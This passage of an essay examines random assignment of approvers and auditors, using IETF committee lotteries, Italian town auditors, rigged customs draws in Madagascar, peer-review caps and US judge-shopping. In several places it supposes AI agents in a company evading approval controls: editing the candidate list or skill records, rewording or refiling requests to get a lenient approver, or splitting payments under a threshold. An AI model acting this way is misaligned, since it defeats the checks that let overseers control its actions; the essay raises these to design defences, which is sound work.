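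Some members drop out after the draw. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), Assos, Baharav and colleagues use records from two assembly organizers to choose reserves who are likely to keep the panel balanced. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) allows for dropouts when choosing the panel itself, while keeping the volunteers' chances of selection close to equal.

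A company can do this more simply by making service part of the job. Bagg wants compulsory service for his juries because people who volunteer differ from people who don't. Relying on volunteers to approve payments could be dangerous, since an employee whom a supplier has already bribed would be especially likely to volunteer.

### A qualified pool: the internet engineers' committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, holds a lottery every year among volunteers who already know its work. The ten people drawn become the voting members of a nominating committee, which proposes new leaders for other bodies to confirm. Current leaders can't volunteer, and the committee can't nominate its own members.

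*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) gives volunteers three ways to qualify. They must have attended three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online, served as chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years, or written at least two of the IETF's published documents in the past five years. These conditions test commitment more than skill, and they are cheap to meet, since attending three meetings online can be free.

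An organization could therefore try to fill the pool with its own people. Duke calculates that if the pool had 300 genuine volunteers, the organization would need to add 365 of its own for an even chance of winning six of the ten seats. That many strangers would have to attend meetings for at least eight months, so somebody would probably notice.

The IETF also allows no more than two members with the same employer, so an attacker needs at least three organizations working together. Duke puts the number of volunteers they would need at 771. A direct calculation gives about 570 if the chair works down the list and skips surplus names, as the rules require, and both figures are well above 365.

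The limit changed the selection in July 2026. Four of the first ten people drawn worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, so the chair kept two of them and went further down the list, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026). Drawing four is not suspicious, because Huawei sends many engineers to the IETF. About 30 of the 192 people on the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) listed Huawei as their employer.

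The IETF doesn't routinely check what volunteers say about their employers. It publishes their names and affiliations and relies on people who know them to spot a false one. BTW Media's *the nomcom lottery and the insider pool* argues that even a fair draw can't show whether the pool already leaves out people who lack the money or contacts to take part.

In the wholesaler's case, the pool might be everyone who has passed a short course on invoices and handled some in the past year, with at most one person per team on any panel. But if the finance director marks the course, she decides who can be drawn.

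### A draw that anyone can repeat

Athenians could watch the dice fall from their allotment machines, but nobody can watch a computer program in the same way. Poland's justice ministry long kept secret how its software assigned cases to judges. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the IETF's method, which lets anyone repeat the draw and get the same names.

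First the committee's chair publishes a numbered list of the volunteers and names a few public lotteries that have not yet taken place. The winning numbers will be the seed, the random input that determines the rest of the draw. Once they are published, anyone can write them in a fixed order and put that text through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a very long number. Changing one character gives a completely different number. Adding a counter to the text (0, then 1, then 2) produces as many long numbers as the draw needs.

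Suppose the wholesaler wants two of its six bookkeepers and one reserve. The published list is 1 Ana, 2 Ben, 3 Chloe, 4 Dev, 5 Elif and 6 Femi. To keep the arithmetic short, say the hash function gives 8,213, then 5,470, then 7,359. Each step divides the hash value by the number of names left on the list, and the remainder plus one is the chosen person's position among them.

| Step | Number | Names left | Remainder | Chosen |
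|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,213 | 6 | 5 | 6th name: Femi |
| 2 | 5,470 | 5 | 0 | 1st name: Ana |
| 3 (reserve) | 7,359 | 4 | 3 | 4th name left: Elif |

The real draw in 2026 worked the same way, with 168 volunteers and winning numbers from four lotteries in different parts of the world. The first hash left a remainder of 20, so the first member was number 21, Luis Contreras of Telefónica. A web page, the *IETF NOMCOM Selection Calculator*, can do the long division on the 39-digit numbers.

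Eastlake prefers lotteries to share prices as a source of randomness, because exchanges suspend trading, companies merge, and newspapers round the figures differently. Someone could conceivably rig a national lottery, but surely for the prize money rather than to influence the choice of a committee of engineers. He recommends using three or four sources, with the strongest last. If the last source had only a few possible results, someone with a little influence over it could work out beforehand which committee each would produce and push for the one they preferred.

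### What goes wrong when the list or the seed changes late

Suppose that, after the lottery, the wholesaler finds that Ben is on long-term leave and deletes his name. The first division is now 8,213 by five, which leaves a remainder of 3 and selects Elif. The second is 5,470 by four, which leaves a remainder of 2 and selects Dev. Femi and Ana both lose their places, even though Ben had not been drawn. Anyone who knows the seed and can delete one name can therefore work out which panel each deletion would produce and choose the one they prefer.

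Eastlake's rule freezes the list on publication, mistakes included. Ben stays at number 2, and if the draw picks him, the chair passes over him and takes the next name, so one error changes at most one seat. People missing from the list must complain before a fixed deadline, and the chair refuses late complaints even when they are justified.

The IETF did not follow this advice in 2006, two years after Eastlake published it. The list came out late and mistakenly included a sitting member of one of the IETF's leadership boards. Although the board member was not drawn, the chair, Andrew Lange, removed the name and repeated the draw with new share-trading figures, according to his notice, which Farber (2006) forwarded in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*. Brian Carpenter, a participant in the debate, thought a fresh draw was the only way to be certain the result was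 unbiased. In the same thread, a participant who signed himself John (2006) replied that a second draw is unbiased only if the decision to hold it is made before anyone has seen the first. Otherwise, whoever can order a new draw can keep doing so until they like the result.

There is no sign that Lange did this, since he consulted several leadership bodies and published his reasons. John's objection is still stronger, because the mistake over the name would have needed no remedy if the list had been frozen.

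Withdrawals can do the same damage as deletions. *On 3797 alternatives* (2023), a message on an IETF mailing list, describes an attacker who works through the possible seeds, finds which version of the list gives the best odds, and has some of his own volunteers withdraw to produce it. This would be laborious for a person, but an AI agent could test every version of the wholesaler's list in well under a second. An agent that maintains the personnel records might also be able to change the list. The company should therefore publish the list somewhere its agents can't edit before the lottery.

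After complaints about the timing, the IETF's chair moved all the lottery dates in 2025 to after the deadline for contesting the list, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025). RIPE, a forum for European network operators, had trouble with an ambiguous deadline when it held a similar draw in December 2024. One volunteer's form arrived so close to the deadline that the chair had to decide which time zone applied.

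Publishing the reserves in order creates another weakness. In the wholesaler's draw, everyone can see that Elif takes the seat if Femi refuses it, so Femi can in effect give it to her, or a friend of Elif's can pressure Femi to step down. Eastlake (2024) proposed a revision of the method that would let the chair reshuffle the remaining names when someone declines, using a secret number chosen before the lotteries. The proposal lapsed without being adopted, and Eastlake notes that some people don't see a problem.

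For a company, the greater difficulty is that suppliers can also learn from a public draw whom to bribe. The wholesaler could publish a list of code numbers instead of names, and give its outside auditor the key matching numbers to names before the lottery. Each bookkeeper would know only her own number. When the term ends, the auditor would publish the key, and anyone could then check that the right people had served.

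## Giving each request to an approver drawn by lot

Once the wholesaler has drawn Femi and Ana as its payment approvers, someone still has to decide which of them reviews the $60,000 invoice. If the agent or its manager can choose, the invoice will tend to go to whichever of the two asks fewer questions. Random assignment removes that choice. In Abbink's bribery game, re-matching partners every round cut favours by two thirds, but there are more ways to cheat in a real office than in a laboratory. The best field evidence that random selection improves checking comes from Italian town halls, and the best evidence of how people get around it comes from a port in Madagascar.

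### Italian mayors lose the choice of their auditors

Outside accountants audit the budget of every Italian town, one in towns with fewer than 15,000 people and three in larger ones. These auditors advise the town as it draws up its budget, check the accounts afterwards and report irregularities to the national Court of Auditors. Under the old rules, the town council appointed them for three years, renewable once. A mayor always has a majority on the council, so in effect mayors chose the people who checked their books.

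The national government changed this in August 2011, when it was under pressure to control public debt. Accountants who want the work now put their names on a list. For each post, a computer at the local office of the interior ministry draws three names in order, and the town must appoint the first person who is eligible and accepts. About one in five of those drawn first refuse, most often because they live far away. Each draw covers a three-year term rather than a single request, but it still prevents the town from choosing its own checker.

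Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, measured how the lot affected town budgets. Italy was tightening budgets everywhere at the time, so simply comparing them before and after 2011 would reveal little about the lot's effect. But each town switched to the lot only when its current auditor's term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015. A town that had appointed its auditor in August 2011, for example, kept that person until 2014. Mayors could not move these dates, so Vannutelli could compare towns that had switched with towns that were still waiting, using the budgets of 5,603 towns from 2007 to 2015. Before the switch, the finances of the two groups had moved in parallel.

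The lot broke most of the links between auditors and the towns they audited:

| Share of auditors who | Mayor chooses | Lot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Got a second term in the same town | 57% | 1% |
| Lived in the town | 31% | Under 1% |
| Shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Towns that had switched increased their budget surpluses by 8%, or about €16 per resident, and their debt repayments by 9%, without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20% while the tax rate stayed the same, apparently because they were taxing buildings that had escaped before. The increase was largest in towns with many undeclared buildings. Vannutelli suggests that mayors had been tolerating tax evasion by their own voters until a stricter auditor made that harder.

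The improvement appeared in the new auditor's first year and lasted through the three-year term. Nobody can use the same method to measure longer-term effects, because every town had switched by 2015 and the accounting rules changed in 2016. In December 2019 the large cities won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees, which suggests that random selection had made a difference to them.

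### New people, broken ties or no second term

The reform brought in new auditors, cut their ties to the towns and ended the hope of reappointment. A company could make any of these changes alone, so it matters which of them helped.

About 22,000 accountants signed up for the list, and some 60% of them had never audited a town. In towns with fewer than 5,000 people, nearly all the improvement in finances came from places that drew one of these newcomers. Larger towns can only draw people who have audited a town before, so the lot mostly reassigned existing auditors among them. Finances in the larger towns also improved, so newcomers don't fully explain the gains.

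Breaking local ties seems to have mattered too. The gains came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. Chance decided which towns got a distant auditor, so this is good evidence that closeness had been part of the problem. Distance matters less for approvers who work at a screen, where the equivalent of living nearby is having worked on the same team as the requester. A company could leave anyone who has done so out of the draw for that request.

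The evidence on reappointment is weaker. Under the old rules, auditors in their second term had nothing more to gain from the mayor. If the hope of a second term had made first-term auditors lenient, choosing auditors by lot should have helped most in towns whose last appointed auditor was in a first term. It did, although Vannutelli calls the evidence only suggestive.

Even without a lot, it may help to stop people from choosing who checks them. Mayors serve five years and auditors three, so under the old system a new mayor sometimes inherited a predecessor's choice of auditor. Towns ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in the years when the sitting mayor had picked the auditor. The lot's effect was about twice as large as this difference for surpluses and more than four times as large for debt repayments. A company too small for a lot could still get some of the benefit by ensuring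 that no manager appoints the person who approves that manager's requests.

### Did the towns' finances improve, or their honesty?

In another study of the reform, *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found the opposite effect on budgets. They estimated that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per resident and that towns failed more of the official tests of financial health. They think this happened because the new auditors made towns stop hiding bad news, not because finances got worse.

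Their evidence for this relies on Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many natural sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1, for example, and invented figures tend to depart from the pattern. After the switch, the accounts moved closer to the pattern in central and southern Italy, where towns had reappointed their auditors more often than in the north, but not in Italy as a whole.

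Vannutelli's figure for surpluses is probably closer to the truth. Barone and colleagues compared towns under the reform with towns in five autonomous regions where it did not apply. Those regions set their own fiscal rules, so budgets there may have changed for unrelated reasons. Vannutelli repeated the analysis and concluded that including these regions most likely explained the disagreement. Barone and colleagues' estimated fall in surpluses also shrinks to between €9 and €15 when they drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end, and they too found that surpluses rose in towns with more than 15,000 people.

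Still, more honest reporting probably contributed to the result. Some Italian towns ran up debts that never appeared in their official budgets, and a town must admit that such a debt exists before repaying it. Vannutelli found that these repayments rose by 27% in towns with a record of corruption investigations and fell by 5% elsewhere. A company that starts drawing its approvers by lot may likewise see more reported problems at first in departments that had been hiding them, which would not be a sign that the lot has failed.

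### Central pay and repeat checks in Gujarat

Choosing a checker by lot does not help much if the party under review still pays the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors routinely underreported factories' pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with over 400 polluting firms. For some of the firms, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had some of the measurements repeated and rewarded accuracy. According to a summary by Barone and colleagues, these auditors reported higher and more truthful readings, and the firms then cut their emissions.

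Duflo and her colleagues made all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much the lot contributed. Italy's reform gives a little more evidence about the lot itself. National rules held municipal auditors' pay within a narrow band both before and after the reform, so the gains there did not come from a change in pay. But those rules also meant that mayors had never had much financial power over their auditors. If the head of purchasing at the wholesaler sets the payment approvers' bonuses, the approvers are more like the Gujarat auditors before the changes, and assigning requests by lot may do little on its own. The company would also need to have someone outside the purchasing department set their pay.

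Repeat checks would also catch approvers who skim, whereas a lot only passes the request from one inattentive person to another.

### How staff rigged the lot at Madagascar's main port

The port of Toamasina collects 78% of Madagascar's non-oil customs revenue. Customs brokers file declarations there for importers, and inspectors check the declared value and set the tax. The rules require the computer to give each new declaration to the inspector with the fewest cases waiting. A broker cannot know whose queue will be shortest, so this works like a random draw in which faster inspectors get more cases. More than 100 customs agencies use the same software. In 162 countries, judges are assigned to cases at random.

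Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, checked whether the port of Toamasina followed its rule of assigning declarations to inspectors at random. Between January 2015 and November 2017, 10.3% of declarations went to an inspector who handled that broker's papers far more often than random assignment would produce. These declarations carried higher taxes and suspiciously low prices. The favoured inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without this corruption scheme, these declarations would have brought in 26% more tax and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher.

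They saw no bribes change hands, but the other evidence is hard to explain innocently. An outside auditor noticed long queues at the office of the head of computing, who normally had no reason to meet clients. Someone was using the system's master account several times a day, although such accounts are usually used for a few major changes a year. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations." The port manager could reassign declarations when an inspector was absent, and his reassignments made the suspicious pairings more common.

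Inspectors with more suspicious pairings looked better on the usual measures of performance. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme sent them the most valuable cargo. The wholesaler could be misled in the same way if it judged its approvers by the money they saved. An approver who had arranged to get all the largest invoices could refuse a few, save more than anyone else and still let a friend's invoices through.

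After seeing the early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors, suspended the head of computing and moved the draw out of the customs service. From 18 November 2017, GasyNet, an outside company, assigned the declarations with its own software. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared but came back about four months later.

Staff had got around GasyNet's draw, which still worked, by briefly turning off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of a new declaration. Over the following year they kept 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) out of the draw. Many of these went to inspectors who had favoured the same brokers before. The new scheme cost the port about 2.6% of its revenue, nearly as much as the old one.

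### Testing a draw for rigging

Anyone with a list of past assignments can look for rigging in the same way. In an average half-year at Toamasina, a broker filed 173 declarations and 16 inspectors shared the work. If every inspector is equally likely to get each declaration, a given inspector should see about 11 from a given broker (173 ÷ 16 = 10.8). Suppose the list shows 30. The chance of 30 or more under an honest draw is

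P = Σ C(173, x) × (1/16)^x × (15/16)^(173 − x), summed over x from 30 to 173

where C(173, x) is the number of ways to pick *x* declarations out of 173. The answer is about 0.00000038, or one in 2.6 million.

That overstates the case, because nobody chose this pair in advance. The port had 46 brokers and 16 inspectors, which makes 736 pairs, and any of them could have had an odd count by chance. Multiplying the probability by 736 gives an upper limit on the chance that any pair reaches 30. That limit is about 0.0003, or one in 3,500, so somebody almost certainly rigged the assignments.

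The correction matters more for less extreme counts:

| Declarations one broker sends to one inspector | Chance for a given pair | Pairs expected among 736 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 0.6% | 4.4 |
| 23 or more | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| 27 or more | 0.001% | 0.008 |
| 30 or more | 0.00004% | 0.0003 |

A fair draw would produce four or five counts of 20 every half-year, so one such count is little reason for suspicion by itself. A port that investigated only counts of 27 or more would have less than a 1% chance of a false alarm each half-year.

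Real inspectors don't all work at the same speed, so Chalendard and colleagues compared how often each broker and inspector were paired with the inspector's actual share of the port's work. They also allowed for the type of goods and the day of the week, since a broker who always files on Fridays will keep getting whoever works on Fridays. The share of suspicious declarations hardly changed, at 10.1%. AI agents can file at any hour, so a company should compare each count with the count expected by chance among the approvers on duty at the time.

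The test detects only approvers who get the same broker or supplier too often. If every inspector in a port were corrupt, brokers would not need to rig the draw and the test would find nothing. It is also weak in a small company. Suppose each of the wholesaler's 40 main suppliers sends 30 invoices a year, and three approvers share them. Each approver should see about 10 from each supplier. With 120 pairs of approver and supplier to examine, only a count of 21 or more would be too high to put down to luck by the same 1% standard. The test would miss a bribed approver who got 18 of her friend's 30 invoices.

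The wholesaler could instead check every assignment directly by using the same repeatable draw as the internet engineers' committee, with the text of each request and a random seed as inputs. The seed must stay secret until the system has locked the request. An agent that knew the seed could keep changing a word in the request until the draw gave the approver it wanted, which would take about three attempts with three approvers.

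### Requests that never reach the draw

Testing the draw cannot reveal a request that somebody kept out of it. GasyNet discovered the missing declarations by comparing those it had assigned with those that had cleared customs. This comparison needs no statistics, but the scheme still ran for about eight months before it was discovered.

A company can likewise compare its draws with what happened. For the wholesaler, every payment above $20,000 on the bank's statement should match a request in the draw. The statement should come directly from the bank, because agents may be able to edit the company's copy.

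An agent could also stay under the threshold by paying a $60,000 invoice in four parts of $15,000. It could do this without intending fraud. If small payments go through at once and large ones take a day, an agent trying to finish quickly may drift towards small ones. The comparison should therefore add up all payments to the same recipient over a month or so.

An agent can also get around random selection by withdrawing a request and filing it again until it draws the approver it wants. If one of three approvers is lenient, the agent has a one-in-three chance of getting her on the first draw and a 70% chance of getting her within three. Sending a repeated request back to the approver who had it before would prevent this. The port manager's reassignments suggest that when an approver is absent, the replacement should also be drawn by lot, and the system should record who asked for the replacement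 and why.

### What a lot costs in expertise

An even draw doesn't account for skill. If the chief engineer understands the payment software much better than her colleagues do, having them review an equal share of the changes to it will let more mistakes through. Computer science conferences have had to solve the same problem, because they assign thousands of papers to reviewers and want each to go to people who know its subject.

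The software that assigns papers to reviewers scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, based partly on what the reviewer has written and partly on bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Some reviewers have abused the bidding by asking for their friends' papers in order to praise them, or for papers they dislike in order to get them rejected.

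The remedy in Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, is to limit the probability of any one pairing. Let S(p, r) be the match score of paper *p* and reviewer *r*, and let x(p, r) be the probability that the reviewer gets the paper. The computer chooses the probabilities that

maximize Σ S(p, r) × x(p, r), summed over all pairs

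on these conditions:

- for each paper, the probabilities add up to the number of reviews it needs
- for each reviewer, they add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take
- no probability exceeds the cap, Q.

When Q is 1, the assignment is the ordinary one, with no randomness. When Q is 0.5, no reviewer can have more than a 50% chance of getting a particular paper, however they bid.

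The computer then has to turn the probabilities into an actual assignment without overloading anyone. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of getting each of two requests. Two separate coin tosses could give both requests to Ana. A single toss avoids this. Heads gives Ana the first request and Ben the second, and tails gives them the reverse. Every pairing still has a 50% chance, and each person gets one request. The method in Jecmen and colleagues repeats this kind of exchange around larger loops of people and papers until every assignment is settled.

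Here is what different caps would cost the wholesaler when one engineer has to approve a software change, and the three candidates have match scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5:

| Cap | Best engineer | Second | Third | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.82 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.77 |

With a cap of 50%, the loss is half the gap between the best candidate and the second best. If the second-best engineer scored 0.3, the loss would be 35% of the match. Training that engineer up to 0.9 would cut the loss to 5%. A company that wants to choose approvers by lot for skilled work should therefore spend money first on training its second-best person.

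Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the total match score. They also simulated a reviewer who tried to get a particular paper by bidding for it and rejecting all the others. Under the ordinary method, the reviewer with the eighth-best expertise for a paper never got it by bidding honestly but always got it by cheating in this way, and the hundredth-best got it by cheating more than a quarter of the time. With the cap, no cheating reviewer had more than a 50% chance.

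The reviewing platform OpenReview has offered the capped method since 2021, and AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, used it in 2022 and 2023. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied a workshop and the 8,450 papers submitted to AAAI in 2022. They estimated that randomizing the assignment reduced the quality of reviews only marginally. They measured quality by how expert and confident the reviewers said they were, so they might have missed reviewers who were confident and wrong. Nobody can measure how much cheating the cap has prevented, because nobody knows who was trying to cheat.

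Saveski and colleagues could make this estimate only because chance had decided some of the pairings, and a company could do the same if it assigned requests by lot. If a lot gives two equally skilled approvers the same mix of requests and one refuses 2% while the other refuses 15%, the requests cannot explain the difference, so the company would know to look at the approvers. Without random assignment, the lenient approver could say that her requests were better.

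A single cap can leave the assignment more predictable than it needs to be. Suppose three reviewers match a paper equally well and the cap is 50%. Giving two of them a 50% chance and the third none scores the same as giving each a third, so the computer may pick the more predictable split. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by making each extra bit of probability count slightly less than the one before. In one version, a probability *x* counts as x − 0.1x². The uneven split then scores 0.95 and the even one 0.967, so the computer picks the even one. NeurIPS, another of the largest AI conferences, used this version in 2024 and 2025.

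A loose cap does little about people who help each other. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a cap of 90% on an artificial conference of realistic size, with 20,000 papers, and on three smaller sets of data. The capped assignments kept between 99.2% and 99.9% of the match score. But in the artificial conference, 172 pairs of past co-authors were assigned to the same paper with the cap, compared with 163 without it. The number of cases in which two people reviewed each other's papers stayed at 86. When Cui and colleagues added penalties for both kinds of pairing, the co-author pairs fell to 21 and the mutual reviews to 1, and the assignment still kept 97.4% of the match score. For a company that requires two signatures, this is another reason to allow only one person per team on a panel.

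Match scores give AI agents something new to manipulate. An agent that maintains the company's skill records could rate a lenient engineer as the best match for every change it proposes. With a 50% cap on each approver's chance of selection, it would get her at most half the time, whatever the scores were. But the cap can't be lower than the number of signatures divided by the number of approvers. If a change needs two signatures and the company has three engineers, one of them will have at least a two-in-three chance of being asked to sign.

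## Random assignment of judges, and how parties still choose their judge

In Madagascar, staff had to tamper with the computer to get around the random assignment of judges. American litigants have often got the judge they wanted without breaking any rule, by filing their case where only one judge could be assigned.

The United States has 94 federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. When a suit arrives, software usually assigns it at random to one of the district's judges. Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, calls this the baseline rule in every federal court, with limited exceptions, such as sending a closely related case to the judge who already has the first one. But many districts are so large that they have divisions with their own courthouses, and some of these districts assign each case to a judge who sits in the division where the plaintiff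 filed it. If only one judge sits in a division, a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there.

Suppose a district has eleven judges. Ten would grant a certain kind of request 40% of the time, and the eleventh would grant it 90% of the time. A plaintiff who is randomly assigned one of the eleven succeeds about 45% of the time. If the eleventh judge is the only one hearing cases in a small town, a plaintiff who files there doubles his chances.

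### Waco and Amarillo

The federal court in Waco, Texas, received five patent suits in 2016 and 2017 combined. In 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became its only district judge and let patent lawyers know he would welcome their cases. In 2020 the court received nearly 800, more than a fifth of the patent suits filed in the country, according to *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* (2021) by the law professors Jonas Anderson and Paul Gugliuzza.

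Because plaintiffs decide where to sue, a judge who wants more patent cases has to appeal to them. Albright often refused to move cases to courts that suited the defendants better, and the appeals court repeatedly overruled him. A company would create a similar incentive if it let its agents choose their approver and paid approvers by the number of requests they handled.

In July 2022 the Western District of Texas began spreading Waco's patent suits among a dozen judges. Many plaintiffs then filed elsewhere. By 2023 the Eastern District of Texas, where one judge hears most of the patent suits, was again the country's busiest patent court.

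Amarillo attracted political cases. Its judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, heard every civil suit filed there. In President Biden's first two years, the state of Texas brought more than two dozen suits against the federal government in Texas courts. It filed several in Amarillo and none in Austin, the state capital, almost 500 miles away. Mead notes that Texas was open about this.

Private groups could also choose their judge. In August 2022 an alliance of anti-abortion doctors' groups incorporated itself in Amarillo, which took little more than some paperwork, and three months later it sued there to overturn the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. The judge there, Matthew Kacsmaryk, suspended the approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court kept the drug on the market and in June 2024 unanimously threw the case out, because the plaintiffs could not show that the approval harmed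 them.

### A policy that courts could ignore

On 12 March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to stop parties from choosing their judge by filing in a division that has only one. It said that any civil suit seeking to block or compel a state or federal policy should go to a judge drawn at random from the whole district (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024). Other suits could stay with a division's only judge. The committee behind the policy reasoned that having a courthouse nearby matters less when the ruling could affect a whole state or the whole country.

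Within weeks the conference clarified that the policy was only advisory. The judges of the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, met on 27 March and decided to change nothing. Their chief judge, David Godbey, pointed out that a federal statute makes each district's chief judge responsible for dividing the work. On the day he announced the decision, Kacsmaryk blocked new banking regulations nationwide at the request of industry groups, according to the Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US Courts' anti-judge-shopping guidelines* (2024).

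Gugliuzza called the policy "entirely toothless". Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told the Daily Journal that district courts almost always follow the conference's guidance, so the refusal in Texas was unusual. But the courts where voluntary rules matter most are the least likely to follow them, since a court that attracts cases from all over the country is more likely than others to have judges who want to keep those cases.

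### What the defenders say

One defence of divisions is that they let people sue near home, so that someone who lives in Amarillo does not have to drive 360 miles to Dallas to sue over a car accident. But the conference's policy does not affect such cases, and the state of Texas could easily have sued in Austin.

Expertise is a better argument for letting plaintiffs choose their judge, at least in Waco, because Albright knew patent law and a random draw may send a patent suit to a judge who rarely sees one. The conference has held since 1995 that district judges should remain generalists, and it considers random assignment useful partly because it deters courts from assigning cases by a judge's supposed abilities. But a court can have some specialization without letting plaintiffs choose. Under a ten-year federal pilot programme that began in 2011, judges in some districts could transfer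 patent cases they drew to colleagues who had volunteered for them.

The third defence of judge shopping is that both sides do it. Senator Mitch McConnell and other Republicans objected that the policy would favour liberal groups, who could still file in districts where Democratic presidents had appointed most of the judges. The objection has some merit. Texas could not have chosen a particular judge under the policy, but a draw from the whole Northern District would still have given it a Republican appointee about 91% of the time, because Republican presidents had appointed ten of the district's eleven active judges.

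Mead replies that choosing a pool of judges is categorically different from choosing the judge. In the example with eleven judges, the difference is one of degree, but it is large. A plaintiff who chooses the pool can expect an average judge from it, while one who chooses the judge can pick the most extreme. Mead argues that when a ruling would bind everyone, the public has an interest in having it made by an average judge rather than an outlier.

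Liberal lawyers have also been caught trying to choose their judge. In April 2022 two legal teams challenged Alabama's ban on gender-transition treatment for minors. When both cases reached Liles Burke, a judge appointed by Trump, the teams withdrew them on the same afternoon. Some of the lawyers filed a new suit in another district a few days later, but that case also went to Burke. In 2023 a panel of three federal judges found that eleven of the lawyers had tried to manipulate the assignment of the case.

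### After the parties changed places

In April 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require random assignment of judges in suits seeking broad orders, and McConnell introduced a rival bill to limit how far such orders could reach. Congress passed neither.

In 2025 the political parties switched positions. Democratic-led states and advocacy groups sued the Trump administration in cities such as Boston, Seattle and San Francisco. Courts there assign cases at random among several judges, so the challengers were choosing a pool of judges. Republicans now complained about single judges who blocked national policies. In April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the No Rogue Rulings Act, which would have limited most orders to the parties in the case. Three randomly chosen judges would have heard cases brought jointly by states from different parts of the country. The bill stalled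 in the Senate.

The Supreme Court did more to change the incentives in June 2025, when it held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. Plaintiffs can still seek broad relief through class actions or by asking a judge to set a regulation aside, so the choice of judge still matters, though less than it did in 2023. A company can similarly reduce the rewards of approver shopping by limiting what one approval allows. An approver who can agree to only one payment is less worth seeking out than one who can add a supplier to a list for automatic payment.

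### Are appeals panels random?

Federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges, and researchers had long assumed that judges were assigned to panels at random. Adam Chilton and Marin Levy tested this in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015) by comparing several years of panel assignments with random panels generated by a computer. They counted the judges on each panel who had been appointed by Republican presidents. In some of the courts, the counts for the real panels differed from those for the random panels by more than chance could easily explain.

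To illustrate such a test, suppose a court has twelve judges, seven appointed by Republican presidents and five by Democratic presidents. Of the 220 possible three-judge panels, 45 (35 all-Republican and 10 all-Democratic) have appointees of only one party. Among 1,000 random panels, about 205 should be of this kind, give or take 25. A count of 150 would be too low to attribute to chance.

The test can't show what that something is. Levy later interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators at five appeals courts for *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2017), and found that none relied on a strictly random draw. The people who drew up the calendars tried to mix the judges but also had to fit in part-time senior judges, and some considered collegiality and efficiency. Most of this looks innocent, but suspicion is sometimes justified. In 1963 Ben Cameron, a judge on the appeals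 court for the Deep South, accused his own chief judge of filling civil-rights panels with sympathetic colleagues.

A company that checks whether its own draw was random has to account for which approvers were on duty, as in the test for rigged customs declarations. If it writes down all such constraints before the draw, nobody can invent one afterwards to explain away a suspicious result.

### Poland's secret software

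Since 2018, software has assigned cases to judges in Poland's ordinary courts. The justice ministry, part of the executive, wrote the program and its rules, and refused to disclose the algorithm. More than three years after the launch, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm could count as public information because it determines which judge gets a case. Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* explains that the court did not decide whether the same was true of the source code. Poland's state auditors had meanwhile found that the ministry had not yet achieved its goal of random and even allocation.

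Nobody outside the ministry could therefore check whether the draw was fair. Waldemar Żurek, who became justice minister in 2025, said that judges called the system "ziobrolotek", a pun on the name of his predecessor Zbigniew Ziobro and a Polish lottery. Citing IT specialists, he claimed that one person in the ministry could decide who got which case, according to 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025). He gave no examples of rigged cases.

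Żurek's remedy changed how panels are chosen but did not address the source code. The software used to draw all three members of a panel. Under an ordinance issued in autumn 2025, it draws only the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case, and the head of the court department picks the other two. The head must follow a procedure set by the court's president after the court's college, a body of judges, has given its opinion on it. Żurek gave delay as his reason, because a judge drawn onto many different panels had to run from hearing to hearing.

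Conservative critics saw a political motive. *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), from the Hungarian institute Alapjogokért Központ, describes the change as abolishing random allocation and manipulating panels in criminal cases. Brussels Signal's *Poland's Supreme Court rejects EU attempts to regulate judicial system* (2025) also says the government ended random assignment. That is an overstatement, since the software still draws the rapporteur.

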